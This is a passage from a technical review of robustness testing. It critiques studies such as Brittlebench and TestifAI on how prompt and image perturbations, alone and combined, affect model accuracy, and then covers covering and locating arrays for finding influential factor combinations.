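In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) cover more kinds of perturbation but very few combinations. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, applying 15 perturbations separately. Six of the perturbations alter words or spacing, three pad the prompt at both ends with quotation marks, spaces or new lines, three add material such as a persona, and three paraphrase the question. Arif and colleagues point out that older text and code suites, including CheckList and ReCode, also test their families of perturbations separately.

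The table shows how many points of accuracy six of the models lost on average across the benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. Negative numbers are gains.

| Perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Common words removed | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
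| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 16.5 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −3.2 |

Typos do the most damage to four of the eight models, quotation marks to three, and extra spaces to Claude Opus 4.5. These rankings also depend on how severe each perturbation is. The typo setting has a 50% chance of altering each word, while the padding adds only five characters at each end.

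In its summary table, *Brittlebench* gives each family's most harmful perturbation instead of the family's average. This makes word-level changes look somewhat worse, because that family has six perturbations that could produce a large drop and the others have three.

The ranking also changes between tasks. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding was the most damaging family for the same model, lowering its score by 44.6 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to padding on GSM8K and gained 11.8 when the prompt included extra material such as a persona.

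In the results for these two tasks, the row called "all perturbations" pools the scores from the three perturbation families and does not report a stacked test. For Qwen3-32B on HumanEval, the row gives 16.45%, which is the mean of the three family scores (0.92, 30.69 and 17.75). The other three cases match in the same way.

Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations in one case, Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, the order mattered, and one perturbation rarely offset another. The model's two largest drops from single perturbations, averaged over all six benchmarks, add up to only 25 points, so the worst pairs probably interact. Confirming this would require the single-perturbation drops on MMLU itself.

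### Share of variance and average harm

*Brittlebench* also measures how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the form of the prompt. Let q_i be the fraction of the versions of question i that the model answers correctly. For one benchmark,

V_prompt = average over questions of q_i(1 − q_i)

V_item = variance of q_i across questions

brittleness share = V_prompt / (V_prompt + V_item)

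To get a model's overall share, Romanou and colleagues add up each kind of variance across the benchmarks before dividing. A question adds nothing to V_prompt if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and it adds the most if the model gets half of the versions right.

The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. By benchmark, it was above half for MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), while differences between questions made up the larger share on the other four.

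A perturbation can have a large share without causing a large loss of accuracy. The next table shows three invented perturbations that each change the outcome of 20 questions out of 100. In each case, the model answers 60 of the other 80 questions correctly both times and 20 wrongly both times.

| Perturbation | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, points | Brittleness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
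| Harmful | 20 | 0 | −20 | 24% |
| Neutral on average | 10 | 10 | 0 | 24% |
| Helpful | 0 | 20 | +20 | 24% |

Each changed question has q = 0.5 and contributes 0.25, so V_prompt is 0.05 in all three rows. The total variance is 0.21. The direction of the changes doesn't affect the result. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and a perturbation reverses every outcome, the prompt's share of the variance is 100% but the average harm is zero.

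V_prompt can be split into variation in average accuracy between versions and variation specific to individual questions. For the harmful perturbation, accuracy is 80% in one version and 60% in the other, a difference that accounts for 0.01 of the 0.05. *Brittlebench* does not make this split, but its data would allow it because every question receives the same list of perturbations.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much average harm contributes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the variance of the 16 average scores (clean and perturbed) is about 0.0004, out of a total of about 0.18, so average harm explains around 0.2% of the variance in its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has much larger drops, it explains around 2%. These estimates leave out shifts that differ between benchmarks, but they are so far below the brittleness shares that most of V_prompt must come from different questions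 failing under different perturbations, or from chance.

A developer deciding whether to put a spelling corrector in front of a model needs to know the average harm from typos, but checking whether users with the same question get the same answer requires counting changed outcomes. The brittleness share measures inconsistency over the whole suite of perturbations, so it can't identify which one is responsible. It also depends on which perturbations the suite includes, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that more aggressive ones would raise it.

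### Repeating identical prompts

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. Their full derivation has a third term for variation between runs, which they assume is negligible because they made the models' choices nearly deterministic. Models behind a commercial interface may still vary between runs, so the researchers describe the prompt component as an upper bound.

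Chance alone can produce a substantial brittleness share. Suppose that, whatever the prompt, a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always answers 20 wrongly, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 20 correctly. Perturbations have no effect on this model, but with 16 versions of each question, its expected brittleness share would still be about 22%.

Running every prompt twice shows how much of the variance is due to chance. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the disagreement rate estimates the variance due to chance. In this example, two runs of the same prompts disagree on about 10 of 100 questions. The estimate is therefore about 0.05, which accounts for all of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

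The same randomness affects single drops. With 20 such questions out of 100, the difference between one clean run and one perturbed run has a standard error of 3.2 points even if the perturbation does nothing. Five runs of each lower it to 1.4 points. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty about whether these 100 questions represent other questions. Reducing that requires a larger set. Perturbations such as typos are random too, so a tester should also draw new misspellings, because repeating a single misspelled version shows only the effect of those particular misspellings.

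The largest drops in *Brittlebench* are too big to be due to chance on benchmarks of this size. *Brittlebench* also finds that a single perturbation changes the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this result is harder to judge. Two of those models are less than 2 points apart on clean prompts, and without repeated clean runs we can't tell how often the ranking would have changed without a perturbation.

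Romanou and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering and found that this reduced the loss due to perturbations from 2.79 to 2.38 points, an interaction of 0.41 points. The standard error of the interaction was 0.3 points, even though their regression used 247,612 answers.

### Covering or searching the combinations

Two studies from 2025 use fewer tests than a full grid, but they are designed to find failures rather than estimate effects. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders. The study used six from a sequence covering array, a list of orders in which any three options appear in every possible relative order.

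GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was tested on 1,467 questions from eight MMLU subjects. Each question appeared with its answer options in the original order and in six other orders, which makes 10,269 prompts instead of the 35,208 needed to test all 24 orders. A question passes if the model chooses the same option in all seven versions, even if that option is wrong. In several cases, the answer differed from the original in at least half of the reordered versions.

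Their array covers the relative order of the options but doesn't put each option in every position. An option that starts first never appears third in the seven versions, and one that starts third never appears second. If a model favors certain positions, the array measures that preference unevenly.

The pass rule is also sensitive to chance. If randomness alone changed the answer to each of the six reordered versions 5% of the time, about 26% of the questions (1 − 0.95⁶) would fail even if order had no effect. Running the original order seven times would show how many failures to expect from chance.

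In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) looked for damaging combinations of text perturbations. They started with 240 single tests, built from 42 perturbation functions, and combined up to four at a time. If any of the tests can be combined, there are about 137 million possible sets, ignoring order. Their search covered 55,732 distinct tests, about 0.04% of that number.

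The study used four genetic algorithms, which repeatedly keep the best candidates, mix their parts and make random alterations. Each candidate was a group of 3 to 30 tests. It scored well if its perturbations often changed the model's output, kept the text similar to the original and used few tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and the tasks were judging a text's sentiment and summarizing it. All four algorithms found better groups than random search.

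Combinations made up only about a third of the tests in the groups that the four algorithms selected, although there are far more combinations than single tests. Hyun and colleagues attribute this to a few strong perturbations. Replacing letters with similar-looking digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding random words and substituting synonyms appeared among the best groups for both models and both tasks.

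This is weaker evidence than a main effect. A genetic algorithm reuses whatever has already worked, so a perturbation can appear often because it was in an early success. The token penalty also favors small groups. A leave-one-out test would be needed to find out whether "m33t" spelling causes a combination's failures. It would have to include repeated runs of the original text, because the search counts any changed output as a failure.

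## TestifAI: predicting three and four changes from tests of one and two

Hyun and colleagues' search finds damaging combinations but gives no estimate for the ones it skips. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) designed TestifAI to supply those estimates. The software tests a model on clean inputs, then with each perturbation alone and with each pair. It then trains a small statistical model on the results to predict the success rate for combinations of three or four perturbations.

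### The count of tests

The tester first chooses the perturbations and their severities. The main example has three perturbations with six levels each, where level 0 means "off".

| Perturbations on | Calculation | Configurations | If order matters | TestifAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Runs |
| One | 3 × 5 | 15 | 15 | Runs |
| Two | 3 × 5² | 75 | 150 | Runs |
| Three | 5³ | 125 | 750 | Predicts |
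| Total | 6³ | 216 | 916 | |

With three perturbations, TestifAI therefore runs 91 configurations and predicts the other 125, which reduces the number of runs by 58%. The reduction grows with the number of perturbations. With four, it runs 171 of the 1,296 configurations and predicts the other 1,125, a reduction of 87%.

The smaller total is correct only if the software always applies the perturbations in the same order. Results for one order may not hold for another, as with Romanou and colleagues' pairs of prompt perturbations.

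### Stopping a test early

TestifAI also has a rule meant to shorten its tests. It perturbs the items in batches of 100, records the model's score on each batch, and stops when the scores in a window of three batches vary by less than 0.005. A batch of 100 scores a whole number of percentage points, so the published algorithm, read literally, stops only when all three batches score exactly the same. This is likely to happen quickly only if the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Comparing running averages would usually end a test much sooner.

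Early stopping saves many more model runs on some tasks than on others. It reduced the number of runs from about 1.1 million to 458,000 on traffic signs, but only from 900,000 to 845,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Stopping early also makes each score less precise. At 90% accuracy, a score from 300 items has a standard error of 1.7 points. An interaction calculated from four such scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points if their errors were independent. That may be acceptable for an average over many configurations, but a tester who wants to know whether two particular perturbations interact should let those tests run to the end.

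### The chi-squared check for independence

If perturbations act independently, the tester can multiply their success rates, as in Arif and colleagues' example, where 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.504. By the same rule, the first two perturbations should give 0.72 together. Before relying on 0.504, the tester can compare 0.72 with the measured rate for that pair. A chi-squared statistic makes this comparison for all the pair configurations at once:

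χ² = Σ over pairs of (measured − predicted)² / [predicted × (1 − predicted) / N]

N is the number of items in each test. Each term is the number of standard errors between the measured and predicted rates, squared. If N is 1,000, the predicted rate is 0.72 and the measured rate is 0.69, the term is 0.03² / (0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 4.5. Under independence, a term averages about 1, so the total for 75 pair configurations should be about 75. It should exceed 96 only 5% of the time.

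When the pairs pass this check, the tester predicts the rate for each triple by multiplying the rates of its three single perturbations. If only blur is independent of the other two perturbations, the tester multiplies blur's single rate by the measured rate for the other two combined.

Multiplying the success rates gives a wrong prediction when the model makes mistakes on clean inputs. One of the models finds objects in driving scenes with 82.2% accuracy. Two changes that had no effect on it would each leave accuracy at 0.822, but the predicted rate for the pair would be 0.822² = 0.676. With 1,000 images, this pair alone would add 98 to the statistic and make the perturbations look strongly dependent. Dividing the product by the clean success rate removes the error.

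With 10,000 images per test, a deviation of one percentage point from 0.72 is more than two standard errors, so the check can reject independence over differences too small to matter. One harmful pair configuration can also go unnoticed in the total. If its measured rate is three standard errors from the prediction, it adds 9 instead of the expected 1, an increase smaller than the total's standard deviation of about 12. The formula also treats the predicted rates as exact, although they come from single tests with their own sampling errors.

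Multiplication can give the wrong success rate for three changes even when it is exactly right for every pair. Suppose a set of images has four equal groups. Blur makes the model fail on groups 3 and 4, low contrast on groups 2 and 4, and shrinking on groups 1 and 4. The model succeeds on 50% of images under each change alone and on 25% under each pair, as multiplication predicts. Under all three changes it succeeds on none, but multiplication predicts 12.5%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this only indirectly, by saying that a triple is "likely independent" in realistic cases when all its pairs are.

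### How the random forest predicts a triple

The reported predictions come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that allows for dependence between perturbations. Each tree sorts configurations into groups with a series of questions, such as whether the blur is above level 2. Its prediction for a configuration is the share of correct answers among the training examples in the same group.

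Each answer from the clean, single and pair tests provides one training example, consisting of the severity levels and whether the model was right. Because the examples contain nothing about the images, the forest can estimate how often the model will fail under a combination, but not on which images.

Arif and colleagues use 100 trees, each of which trains on all the data and can use any perturbation in any question. These settings remove the usual sources of variety in a forest, so the 100 trees probably give almost the same predictions as one.

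A tree's predictions are averages of results in its training data, which limits how far it can extrapolate. Suppose each perturbation has only one severity, and a model has these success rates:

| Perturbations on | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Blur | 90 |
| Low contrast | 85 |
| Shrinking | 80 |
| Blur, low contrast | 78 |
| Blur, shrinking | 72 |
| Low contrast, shrinking | 60 |

The forest can't predict less than 60% for all three, because no configuration in its training data scored lower. A simple formula that uses the same seven results gives a lower figure. It assumes that the pairwise effects carry over on the multiplicative scale and that there is no additional three-way effect:

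(0.78 × 0.72 × 0.60 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.52

If adding a third severe change lowers success below every pair result, the forest's estimate will be too high. Arif and colleagues compared forests with other learning methods, including neural networks, and chose forests because they needed the least data for comparable accuracy. They do not report a comparison with a formula like this one, so it is unclear how much the forest improves on it.

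### Accuracy on five tasks

To check the predictions, Arif and colleagues also ran every configuration that TestifAI would normally skip. The tests with three perturbations use the first three in each row of the table. The last column gives the reduction in model runs for those tests, including early stopping.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy, % | Perturbations | Fewer runs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
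| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 61.6 |
| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2 | Translation, scale, contrast, brightness | 73.2 |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6 | Darkening, codec error, blur, exposure | 83.0 |
| Duplicate questions | RoBERTa | 91.2 | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 58 |

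On CIFAR-10 and the duplicate questions, every prediction was within 5 points of the measured rate. Over all five tasks, more than 90% of predictions were within 10 points, but that includes the 91 configurations from the training data, where the errors should be close to zero. If all the larger errors were on triples, as many as 17% of them could be wrong by more than 10 points. The direction of the errors is unclear because the paper's formula makes overestimates positive, while its text calls positive errors underestimates.

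A tester can also ask for the average over a region of the grid, such as every configuration with zoom above level 2. The most severe region that Arif and colleagues examined has all three perturbations at level 3 or higher. None of its 27 triples was measured, and its largest error on any task was 10.9 points. The paper's summary figure is an aggregate error below 7%, but averaging lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, and some regions consist largely of measured results. In the mildest region, for example, TestifAI runs 19 of the 27 configurations.

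Arif and colleagues chose the forest settings that gave the lowest error on a set of measured triples. If the final evaluation included those triples, the reported accuracy is somewhat optimistic. A tester who runs only singles and pairs would have no measured triples to use for tuning.

Prediction accuracy also depends on the task. The errors were larger and more variable for digits and traffic signs than for the other three tasks, even though those two had at least 10,000 images per test and two of the others had 1,000 or fewer items. Arif and colleagues attribute this to how predictably the models respond to combined changes, some of which have little or no effect. If a third change does nothing, predicting the triple from the pair is easy, so a low error on such a task is weak evidence of accuracy on harder ones.

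### Low-order tests or a random sample

A tester with a fixed budget could instead pick tests at random from the whole grid, including some triples. Arif and colleagues compared this with an ordered selection, which takes singles first, then pairs, and so on. They increased the share of the grid used for training from 10% upward, repeated each experiment ten times, and measured the squared error on the remaining configurations.

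Ordered selection had a lower error with both three and four perturbations, and on most tasks it needed only 20 to 30% of the grid to predict the rest well. With four perturbations, training only on single perturbations and pairs gave errors comparable to those with three.

But the two strategies were evaluated on different configurations. Once an ordered selection has used all the singles and pairs, only higher-order configurations are left to predict, while a random selection leaves a mixture. Testing both on the same held-out triples would have made the comparison fairer. The study also didn't include a balanced fraction of the grid, which would have been a stronger baseline than a random sample.

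### What the measured pairs settle about blame

For three perturbations at chosen severities, TestifAI measures seven of the eight on/off combinations and predicts only the one with all three on. The drop in score from each perturbation alone comes from two measured scores, and each pairwise interaction with the third perturbation off comes from four.

The leave-one-out gain compares the full stack with a measured pair. In the invented example above, the gains depend on the stack's score as follows.

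| Perturbation removed | Success afterward, % | Gain if the stack scores 60% | If it scores 52% | If it scores 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 60 | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Low contrast | 72 | 12 | 20 | 42 |
| Shrinking | 78 | 18 | 26 | 48 |

Undoing the shrinking helps most in every column because the same unmeasured score is subtracted to get each gain. The tester can therefore choose which of the three perturbations to fix first without testing all three together, and needs the prediction only to estimate the size of the gain. With four perturbations, removing one leaves three, whose combined score is also predicted, so errors in the forest's predictions can change the ranking.

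A score of 30% would mean that the three changes together do much more harm than their pairwise effects imply. Tests of one or two changes cannot reveal such a three-way interaction, so TestifAI has to assume sparsity. If a tester calculates a three-way interaction from the forest's prediction, the result depends on how the trees grouped the training examples, so it is not evidence about the model being tested.

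If the tester cares about only one set of severities, one more test is enough, since running all the perturbations together at those levels completes the factorial design. For the whole grid, Arif and colleagues recommend a small number of triple tests when someone suspects a higher-order interaction, but they leave identifying such cases automatically to future work. Adding some triples to the training data improved their predictions for four perturbations.

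Testing random triples can at least show whether the forest is generally reliable. If 21 of the 125 predictions were wrong by more than 10 points, a random sample of 20 triples would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. But if the model failed unexpectedly at only one triple, the sample would include it 16% of the time.

### Unreadable inputs

Several changes together can make an image unreadable, and a wrong answer is then not evidence of a weakness in the model. TestifAI addresses this with automatic quality scores. For images it uses the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the perturbed and original sets. A lower distance means the sets are more alike. For text it uses BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. A higher score means the texts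 are closer in meaning.

Arif and colleagues calculated these scores for all 1,296 configurations of four perturbations. They then predicted the scores for three and four perturbations from those for one and two, as they had done for accuracy. The average error was close to zero on three tasks but about 0.1 on digits and traffic signs.

A tester can exclude configurations whose predicted quality is too low. On the driving scenes, images with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to the researchers. One version of a street scene had all four changes, a total severity of 10, and a KID of about 0.04. Another had only three changes and the same total severity, but a KID of 0.088. The researchers judged the first probably valid and the second probably not. A limit on the number of changes or their total severity would not have excluded the second while keeping the first.

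A threshold doesn't work equally well in every case. On CIFAR-10, some images with the same KID were recognizable and others were not, and some with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. KID also describes a whole set of images, so a tester can't use it to judge whether one particular failure was fair. With BERTScore, replacing a word with a near-synonym may hardly affect the score even if it changes whether two questions mean the same thing.

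The score used to measure how much an input has changed can affect which combinations seem worth investigating. In *TESTNAV*, Arif and colleagues looked for the best trade-offs between a large loss of accuracy and a small change to the input. On an image task, they found 27 such configurations using KID and 27 using SSIM, which compares the visual structure of each image with its original. Sixteen of the KID configurations combined three or four changes, compared with six of the SSIM configurations. Asking people to label a sample of the perturbed images would check more directly whether the right answer is still visible.

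### Evidence from larger models

The models in the five tasks are small, specialized classifiers and detectors, and nobody appears to have tested TestifAI's forest on a large language model. *TESTNAV* includes a program-writing model with about two billion parameters, but the study searches for damaging combinations and does not retest the forest's predictions. It ran all 1,296 configurations on every task, so its data could be used for such a test by training the forest on the 171 low-order results and predicting the rest.

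*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about pairs of changes. The study tested four language models on questions rewritten in the style of beginning English learners from eight language backgrounds, questions with typos, and questions with both. The table shows accuracy on MMLU at the highest typo rate, averaged over the eight backgrounds. The last two columns are predictions from the results for each change alone.

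| Model | Clean | Learner English | Typos | Both | Plain product | Product divided by clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 66.0 | 56.9 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 24.3 | 35.1 |

For the first three models, dividing by the clean rate brings the prediction within about half a point of the measured score. TestifAI's plain product is 9 to 16 points too low, so its independence check would indicate strong dependence, even though the adjusted product shows almost none.

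LLaMA-3-8B seems to be an exception, scoring 7 points above the adjusted prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to saturation, where a second perturbation does little further harm after the first. But LLaMA's clean score may be wrong. It is identical to Qwen's, and it falls by 10.5 points at the lightest typo rate, compared with 0.6 to 2 points for the other three models. On learner English, the same typos lower LLaMA's score by only about 1 point. A clean score that was too high would make both separate losses look too large and make the perturbations appear to interact. Repeating the clean test would show whether the score is too high.

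The paper also reports a strong interaction for ChatGPT-5.2 on MMLU, with a joint loss about 11 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses. But the accuracies it prints give a difference of less than one point at every typo rate.

Results on other tasks are less regular. On mathematics problems, the separate losses add up to the joint loss almost exactly on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 points across conditions. In multi-turn conversations, which another language model graded for quality, the two perturbations together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and less for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester therefore can't assume that two perturbations that look independent on one task will be independent on another. The study has no third perturbation, so it doesn't show whether results from pairs would predict the effects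 of larger combinations on these models.

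## Locating arrays: finding the influential settings among 75 network factors

TestifAI runs each pair of perturbations as a separate configuration, so its number of tests grows with the square of the number of perturbations. Software testers avoid most of those tests by putting many pairs into each one. They use covering arrays, lists of tests in which every combination of settings for any t factors occurs at least once. A factor can be anything the tester controls, including a perturbation with several severities. In *Locating Arrays*, Aldaco, Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2015) give an example with five on/off factors, where six tests cover all 40 pairs of settings, compared with the 32 tests needed for a full factorial.

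A covering array with t = 2 includes any harmful pair of settings, but the failures may not show which pair caused them. Locating arrays contain extra tests to identify the pair. Aldaco and colleagues used a locating array with 421 tests to look for the most influential settings in a simulated wireless network with 75 factors.

### Software faults that need only a few settings

Covering arrays are useful only if failures depend on few settings at a time. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports this pattern in software from several fields. In a NASA database application, a single parameter value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. The figures for a web server were lower, at roughly 40%,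 70% and almost 90%.

NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that failures in medical devices involved one to four variables, and that none of the thousands of failure reports from all fields involved more than six. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude was set to 0 meters and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. Most of the evidence comes from naturally occurring faults, although NIST notes that one study, of a system called TCAS, used errors that researchers had planted.

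Failure reports may understate the number of complicated faults, because a fault that needs seven unusual settings may never cause a failure in use, or nobody may work out its cause. The evidence also comes from ordinary programs, and the fault in Kuhn's example corresponds to a condition in the code that checks two variables. A neural network has no such explicit conditions, so these figures are not evidence that its failures depend on only a few perturbations.

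### Two suspects in the same test

*Robustness of Recovery in Locating Array-Based Screening Experiments* (Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2019) gives a small example with three factors. Factor A has two settings, and B and C have three each. Below, A2 means factor A at setting 2. Each of the last two columns shows which tests would fail if a particular pair of settings always caused a failure and nothing else did.

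| Test | A | B | C | If A2 with C3 is harmful | If B2 with C3 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | pass | pass |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | pass | pass |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | pass | pass |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | pass | pass |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | fail | fail |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | pass | pass |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | pass | pass |
| 10 (added) | 1 | 2 | 3 | pass | fail |
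| 11 (added) | 1 | 3 | 1 | pass | pass |
| 12 (added) | 2 | 1 | 2 | pass | pass |

The first nine tests are a covering array because they include all 21 pairs of settings. But A2 with C3 and B2 with C3 each occur only in test 7. If only test 7 fails, either pair could be responsible, and repeating the nine tests would not show which one. The two pairs are aliased, as effects can be in a small fractional factorial design. Eleven of the 21 pairs occur in exactly the same tests as at least one other pair.

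Test 10 combines B2 and C3 without A2, so it fails only if B2 with C3 is the harmful pair. After adding tests 11 and 12, every pair and every single setting occurs in a different set of tests. That takes 12 tests, compared with 18 for the full factorial.

### Locating and detecting arrays

Colbourn and McClary (2008), in *Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults*, turned this property into a general definition. They use "interaction" for a particular combination of settings, such as A2 with C3, and the theory treats a single setting as an interaction of size one. For a set of interactions 𝒯, let ρ(𝒯) be the set of tests that contain at least one of them. An array can locate up to d interactions of up to t settings each if, for any two such sets,

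ρ(𝒯₁) = ρ(𝒯₂) only when 𝒯₁ = 𝒯₂

In other words, different causes always produce different patterns of failure. The definition leaves out redundant sets, such as A2 together with A2-and-C3, because if A2 is harmful, every test with that pair fails anyway. The 12 tests above have d = 1 and t = 2.

Suppose tests 7 and 10 fail. A setting or pair that appears in any passing test can't be the cause, which leaves only two candidates, A2 with C3 and B2 with C3. Test 10 doesn't contain A2 with C3, so B2 with C3 must be the cause.

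A detecting array meets a stricter condition that makes the last step unnecessary. If there are at most d harmful interactions, they are exactly the ones that never occur in a passing test. *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) points out that this can make decoding faster, because the tester only has to list the interactions that appear solely in failed tests. The 12-test array is not a detecting array, because when B2 with C3 is the real fault, A2 with C3 also appears only in failed tests.

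The limit d is necessary because different sets of faults can produce the same failures. If tests 8, 9 and 11 fail, no single pair would produce exactly those failures. They could come from two harmful pairs, either A2 with B3 and B3 with C1, or B3 with C1 and B3 with C2. Even a full factorial has this problem if every test fails, because every interaction then remains a suspect. Arrays that locate more than one interaction are hard to construct. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) presents what are believed to be the first non-trivial arrays that locate two.

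Locating arrays that identify one interaction stay small as factors are added. Seidel (2018) constructed them with 14 tests for ten on/off factors and 31 tests for 100. Giving each factor more settings increases the number of tests more than adding factors does. In his tables, ten factors need 34 tests with three settings each and 65 with four.

### A wireless network with 75 factors

Aldaco and colleagues simulated a network of moving wireless devices that pass data without fixed infrastructure. They measured throughput, the rate at which file data arrived. The 75 factors included the size of the data packets, the area in which the devices moved, and the way the simulator introduced transmission errors. Each factor had between two and ten settings, so trying every combination would have taken more than 10⁴³ tests.

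They combined three copies of a covering array of 143 tests, shuffling the labels of the settings in each copy. The resulting 429 tests could already detect one interaction of up to two settings. They then added three tests and removed 11 redundant ones. In the final array of 421 tests, for any two candidate interactions, at least two tests contain only the first and at least two contain only the second. They ran each test ten times, for 4,210 simulations in all, and averaged the results.

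Throughput has no natural pass or fail, so the tester can't cross out the interactions in passing tests. The researchers instead built a regression model one term at a time. For every setting and every pair of settings, their procedure compares the tests that contain it with the tests that don't. It adds the term that best explains the difference, refits all the coefficients, and repeats the search on the residuals, the part of the results that the model doesn't yet explain.

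The paper illustrates one step with eight tests of four factors, each with two settings. Throughput averages about 143,700 bits per second with one data flow and 12,400 with 18, a difference of about 131,300. Aldaco and colleagues choose the number of flows as the first term and write that it has the largest difference of any setting or pair. But in their data, one flow combined with large packets has a larger difference, about 199,100. Only two of the eight tests contain that pair, and one of them has by far the highest throughput, so the pair's average is much less reliable.

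This imbalance is worse in the full array, where some settings of two-level factors occur about 200 times, while pairs of settings from ten-level factors occur only a few times. The researchers therefore used rank-based tests to compare candidates only with others that occur about equally often, then chose among the top candidates using a standard measure of model fit.

After 12 rounds, the model had eight single settings and four pairs, involving nine of the 75 factors. It explained 84% of the variation in the natural logarithm of throughput. These were the first six terms:

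| Setting or pair of settings | Coefficient, log throughput |
|---|---|
| Errors follow a uniform distribution | +4.4 |
| Errors affect whole packets | +4.0 |
| Both of the above | −4.7 |
| Packets of 64 bytes | −1.6 |
| Devices always request permission to send | −1.5 |
| Packets of 128 bytes | −1.2 |

The first three rows show a harmful pair of settings. Uniform errors raise log throughput by 4.4, errors in whole packets raise it by 4.0, and the two together raise it by 4.4 + 4.0 − 4.7 = 3.7. Throughput is therefore low only when errors follow an exponential distribution and affect individual bits. Ignoring the smaller interactions, throughput with that pair is about 40 to 80 times lower than when either or both settings are changed.

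### Checks on the nine factors

All 12 terms passed a significance test, but that is weak support because the procedure had picked them from more than 11,000 candidates. Aldaco and colleagues therefore ran a full factorial experiment on the nine selected factors, using two extreme settings of each and fixing the other 66 factors at their defaults. This took 512 configurations with ten runs each. All the main effects and interactions in the screening model were significant again, and the four strongest terms were the same, though in a different order.

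The factorial also showed that more than 30 of the 45 possible main effects and pairwise interactions were significant, so influence was spread across more effects than the 12 terms suggest. The locating array had identified the strongest effects but missed many weaker ones. Because the factorial varied only the factors the array had selected, it couldn't reveal any important factor the array had missed.

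A third experiment varied all 75 factors at random in 100 new tests. The researchers used the factorial results to predict throughput in these tests, and about 94% of the predictions fell within one standard deviation of the simulated results. This is a lenient standard because throughput varies so widely. The average prediction was 13,946 bits per second, about a third below the simulated average of 20,892.

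Seidel later analyzed the same 421 results with a different program, which kept the 50 best models and counted how often each factor appeared. The eight most frequent factors were all among the original nine, and the remaining one ranked 12th. He also recovered three of the four original interactions. The interaction that appeared most often, between the size of the area and the permission to send, was not in the original model, although it was significant in the full factorial. This agreement supports the original analysis but is not independent evidence, since both programs used the same simulations.

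Locating arrays have also been tested on physical equipment. Seidel describes a wireless testbed in Belgium where 109 tests covered 24 factors. A full factorial design would have required more than 10¹³ tests. For voice quality, the three factors his program ranked highest were among the four that an earlier analysis had selected.

### Success rates that shift by degrees

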